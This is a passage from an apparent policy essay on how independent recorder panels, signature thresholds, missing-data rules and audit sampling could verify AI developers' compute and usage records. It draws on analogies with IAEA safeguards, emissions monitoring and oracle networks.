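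This depends on a second panel that always finds the truth, which the white paper assumes. That panel can look up more sources to check the price of a currency, but for a training run that ended last month, it has only the evidence that somebody preserved. The developer could also try to bribe the second panel, and if this cost less than $1 billion, the first panel's deposits wouldn't protect the record. An alarm therefore needs to lead to a different kind of evidence, such as a replay of the computation or an inspection of the chips. The white paper also requires recorders to put down a second deposit, which they lose if their alarm was wrong. This discourages frivolous alarms, but it might also discourage a recorder that is only 60 percent sure.

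Paying recorders for agreeing with one another would be a mistake. Suppose each recorder earns p dollars for voting with the majority, and a briber promises slightly more than p to anyone who votes for a false value and ends up in the minority. Voting falsely then pays at least as well as voting truthfully, whatever the others do, so everyone may do it. If they do, the false value wins the majority and the briber owes nothing. Chainlink's white paper calls this a p-plus-epsilon attack. Bonuses should instead depend on how well a recorder's reading matches a later independent check, as they did in Gujarat.

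Another difficulty is that G can change. UMA, the token-based voting system that Polymarket uses, depends on knowing at all times how much someone could gain by corrupting a vote. Its documentation says others can rely on its results without registering, and lists this as an unsolved problem. A compute record could have the same problem. A panel set up to serve one law might later supply figures for export controls, insurance contracts and a treaty. Each new use makes a false entry more valuable, but the recorders' deposits stay the same unless somebody raises them.

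### False accusations and missed violations

Honest recorders also make mistakes, and the right value of k depends on which mistakes do more harm. Suppose seven recorders each either sign the developer's figure or object to it. Assume that each honest recorder objects to a true figure 10 percent of the time and signs a false one 20 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent.

| Signatures required (k) | Objections that stop the entry | Chance of stopping a true entry | Chance of accepting a false one |
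|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 15% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.27% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.02% | 15% |

Suppose 10 percent of figures are false. If a missed violation and a false accusation are equally harmful, requiring four signatures gives the lowest expected harm. Five are better once a missed violation is more than about seven times as harmful as a false accusation, and three are better if a false accusation is more than five times as harmful as a missed violation. These numbers will change with the assumed error rates, but a more dangerous violation will always favor a higher threshold k.

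The two costs depend heavily on what happens after an objection. A mistaken objection could cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars if it leads straight to a ban on releasing the model, but little if it leads to a two-day inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates raising an alarm from deciding what it means. Its safeguards glossary describes a false alarm probability that is "generally very small", with 1 percent as an example. It also explains that an anomaly on a seal or camera doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has removed nuclear material, and that inspectors settle the matter by measuring the material.

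A panel of seven could do this by requiring five signatures and sending inspectors whenever three recorders object. An honest developer with one entry a week would face about 1.3 mistaken inspections a year, which seems tolerable. If two objections were enough, it would face nearly eight. Only the inspectors' findings would justify a penalty, so a competitor that bribed three recorders could trigger needless inspections but couldn't get the developer punished.

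### When recorders disagree or can't get in

With a high k, some weeks will have no accepted entry, so the rules have to say in advance what a gap means. American power plants have worked under such rules for years. Many must measure their emissions continuously, and eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* tells them which number to enter when a monitor fails. For sulfur dioxide, the number depends on how reliably the monitor has been working:

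| Share of time with valid data | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 24 hours) | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 8 hours) | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
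| Below 80% | Highest value the plant could potentially emit | The same |

An occasional fault has almost no effect on the plant, but a plant that often loses data has to report more pollution than it probably produced. This gives the plant a reason to repair its monitor, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone broke it on purpose.

The same idea would work for chip-hours. In an ordinary week, the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples does 4.8 × 10^24 operations. If the recorders lose a week of data, that week could count under the rule as full-speed training on every chip in 8-bit format, which comes to 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is five times the likely figure and more than twice the EU's threshold. Less than three days of missing data would reach the threshold, so a developer would gain nothing by cutting power to the instruments.

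Using the worst-case figure would be unfair if the recorders caused the gap. It is appropriate when the developer has refused access or cut off an instrument, and the IAEA lists obstructing inspectors among the ways to conceal a diversion of nuclear material. When the recorders had access but didn't report, they should lose their fee or deposit, and a replacement panel should take over. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a similar penalty for auditors who vote on the reasoning of AI systems. Those who commit to a vote but don't reveal it forfeit their stake for that round, so they can't abstain without penalty once they see that a vote is going against whoever bribed them.

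Sometimes all the recorders report and their readings still differ. UMA postpones a vote to the next round if no answer gets at least half of the votes. Postponement is reasonable when more information is coming, but two groups of meters that give different readings this week will probably do so next week too. The panel should instead publish the range of readings, use the highest for legal thresholds in the meantime, and send someone to recalibrate the instruments. A developer could get this provisional figure lowered by opening its data for a replay, which would give it a reason to help resolve the discrepancy.

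A worst-case figure can replace an unknown quantity, but not an unknown identity, such as which model answered customers on Tuesday. In that case, the regulator could treat the service as running an unregistered model until the developer proved otherwise.

### A number for each kind of record

Nobody has published recommended panel sizes for AI records. The ones below are judgments based on the assumptions above.

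| Record | Recorders and rule | Colluders needed to forge it | The developer's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable computation | 3 checkers, any of whom can refute it | 3 | Replaceable for model answers, checked only for large training runs |
| Meter reading | 7 recorders, 5 signatures | 5 | Replaceable for energy and chip-hours, checked only for operations |
| Cloud bill | The cloud company and 1 independent count | 2 | Replaceable for hours rented, checked only for their use |
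| Software hash | 10 witnesses, 8 signatures | 6 | Replaceable where users' software enforces the log |
| Usage total | The customer's signature on each receipt, plus 3 auditors for a random sample | 1 for an unlogged request | Checked only |
| Claim that nothing else was run | No number is enough | – | Neither |

A repeatable computation needs few checkers, because a single honest one can refute a false result. If each of three checkers independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are is 0.1 percent. A common cause could still corrupt all of them, but as long as the data survive, a skeptic can bring in a fourth checker later. For model answers, such checks could replace the developer's account of what it computed if the developer made its model available in a sealed room. Repeating a frontier training run exactly isn't practical yet, so for training,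 checkers can only test samples of the log.

A meter reading can't be repeated, so the recorders have to vote on it. Requiring signatures from five of the seven recorders makes forgery difficult if recorders also reject medians far from their own readings, and it lets any three recorders block an entry and bring in inspectors. Three sensor designs among the seven would be a reasonable minimum, since repeated measurements with the same type of sensor don't reduce what the IAEA's glossary calls systematic error. The recorders' record of energy and chip-hours at a declared site could replace the developer's own, but their estimate of the number of operations could only be used to check the developer's figure, since they would have to assume how efficiently the chips ran.

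The second recorder should measure something other than the hours on the cloud bill, such as the number of chips in the building or the electricity they used, because more signatures on copies of the bill would add no evidence about the hours. If the two figures are consistent and the developer doesn't own the cloud company, they are better evidence of the hours rented than the developer's log.

A software hash is identical for every honest witness and takes almost no effort to sign, so a larger panel is practical. The most likely attack is a split view, in which different witnesses are shown different versions of the log. Chrome requires certificates to be logged by two operators, so two companies would have to collude. If five of seven witnesses must sign, three who signed both versions could be enough, because the four honest witnesses could split evenly between them. If eight of ten must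 sign, it would take six. Three silent witnesses could still hold up a new release, but a developer can usually wait a day for a substitute. An outside log can replace the developer's list of approved software for services whose users' devices refuse unlogged software, but not for internal use.

Usage totals require several tools at once. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a network in which many people's computers answer AI requests, and it uses signed receipts, a public log and audits for different purposes. Receipts show that both sides acknowledge a transaction. The log shows whether the operator later removed or changed a receipt. Audits test whether the computer did the work as agreed. To decide which receipts to audit, the network hashes each one together with a public random number and checks whether

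H(label ‖ H(receipt) ‖ random number) / 2^256 < p,

where p is the share it wants to audit. The left side works like a random number between 0 and 1, so with p = 0.01 about one receipt in a hundred qualifies. The random number becomes public only after the deadline for logging receipts. The operator therefore can't know in advance which ones will face an audit, and afterward anyone can recompute the selection. If a receipt is missing, the case goes to a dispute procedure instead of counting as a job that the audit happened to skip.

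To verify an AI developer's records, three auditors should probably examine each sampled receipt, and all three should have to approve it. Drawing one auditor at random would be cheaper, but a briber could promise in advance to pay whichever one was chosen. Chainlink's white paper calls this prospective bribery, and because of it, keeping the draw secret adds less protection than one might expect.

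The weak point is the customer, who can agree to use a model without receipts. If a government agency did this, as the customer in the midnight file might have, its 5 million requests would never enter the log. The receipts therefore establish only a minimum, and a developer can understate its usage with the help of a single customer. Meters could narrow the gap by measuring computing that the receipts don't account for, but only the developer would have a complete total.

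Sampling can test that total. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

s = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items, D is the smallest number that would have to be false to hide the amount in question, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. Suppose the developer reports 8,760 hourly totals a year, each covering about the same usage, and wants to hide 1 percent of it. If it falsifies whole hours, it needs at least 88 of them, and auditors who check 294 hours have a 95 percent chance of finding one. But the developer could instead leave 1 percent out of every hour. Any single check would then include a false entry, but auditors would notice only if they could measure usage to better than 1 percent.

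The claim that nothing else was run is different, because recorders can't sign for places they haven't seen. The IAEA makes a comparable claim about whole countries when it draws what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities. It does this only for countries that have accepted an additional protocol, which extends the agency's powers. It must find no sign of diverted declared material, undeclared processing at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. The agency evaluates all the relevant information it has, and no set number of inspectors' signatures can replace that evaluation.

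An AI inspectorate with similar powers could reach a similar judgment about a developer. The judgment would still mean only that inspectors had found no sign of another run, and its reliability would depend on where they had been able to look.
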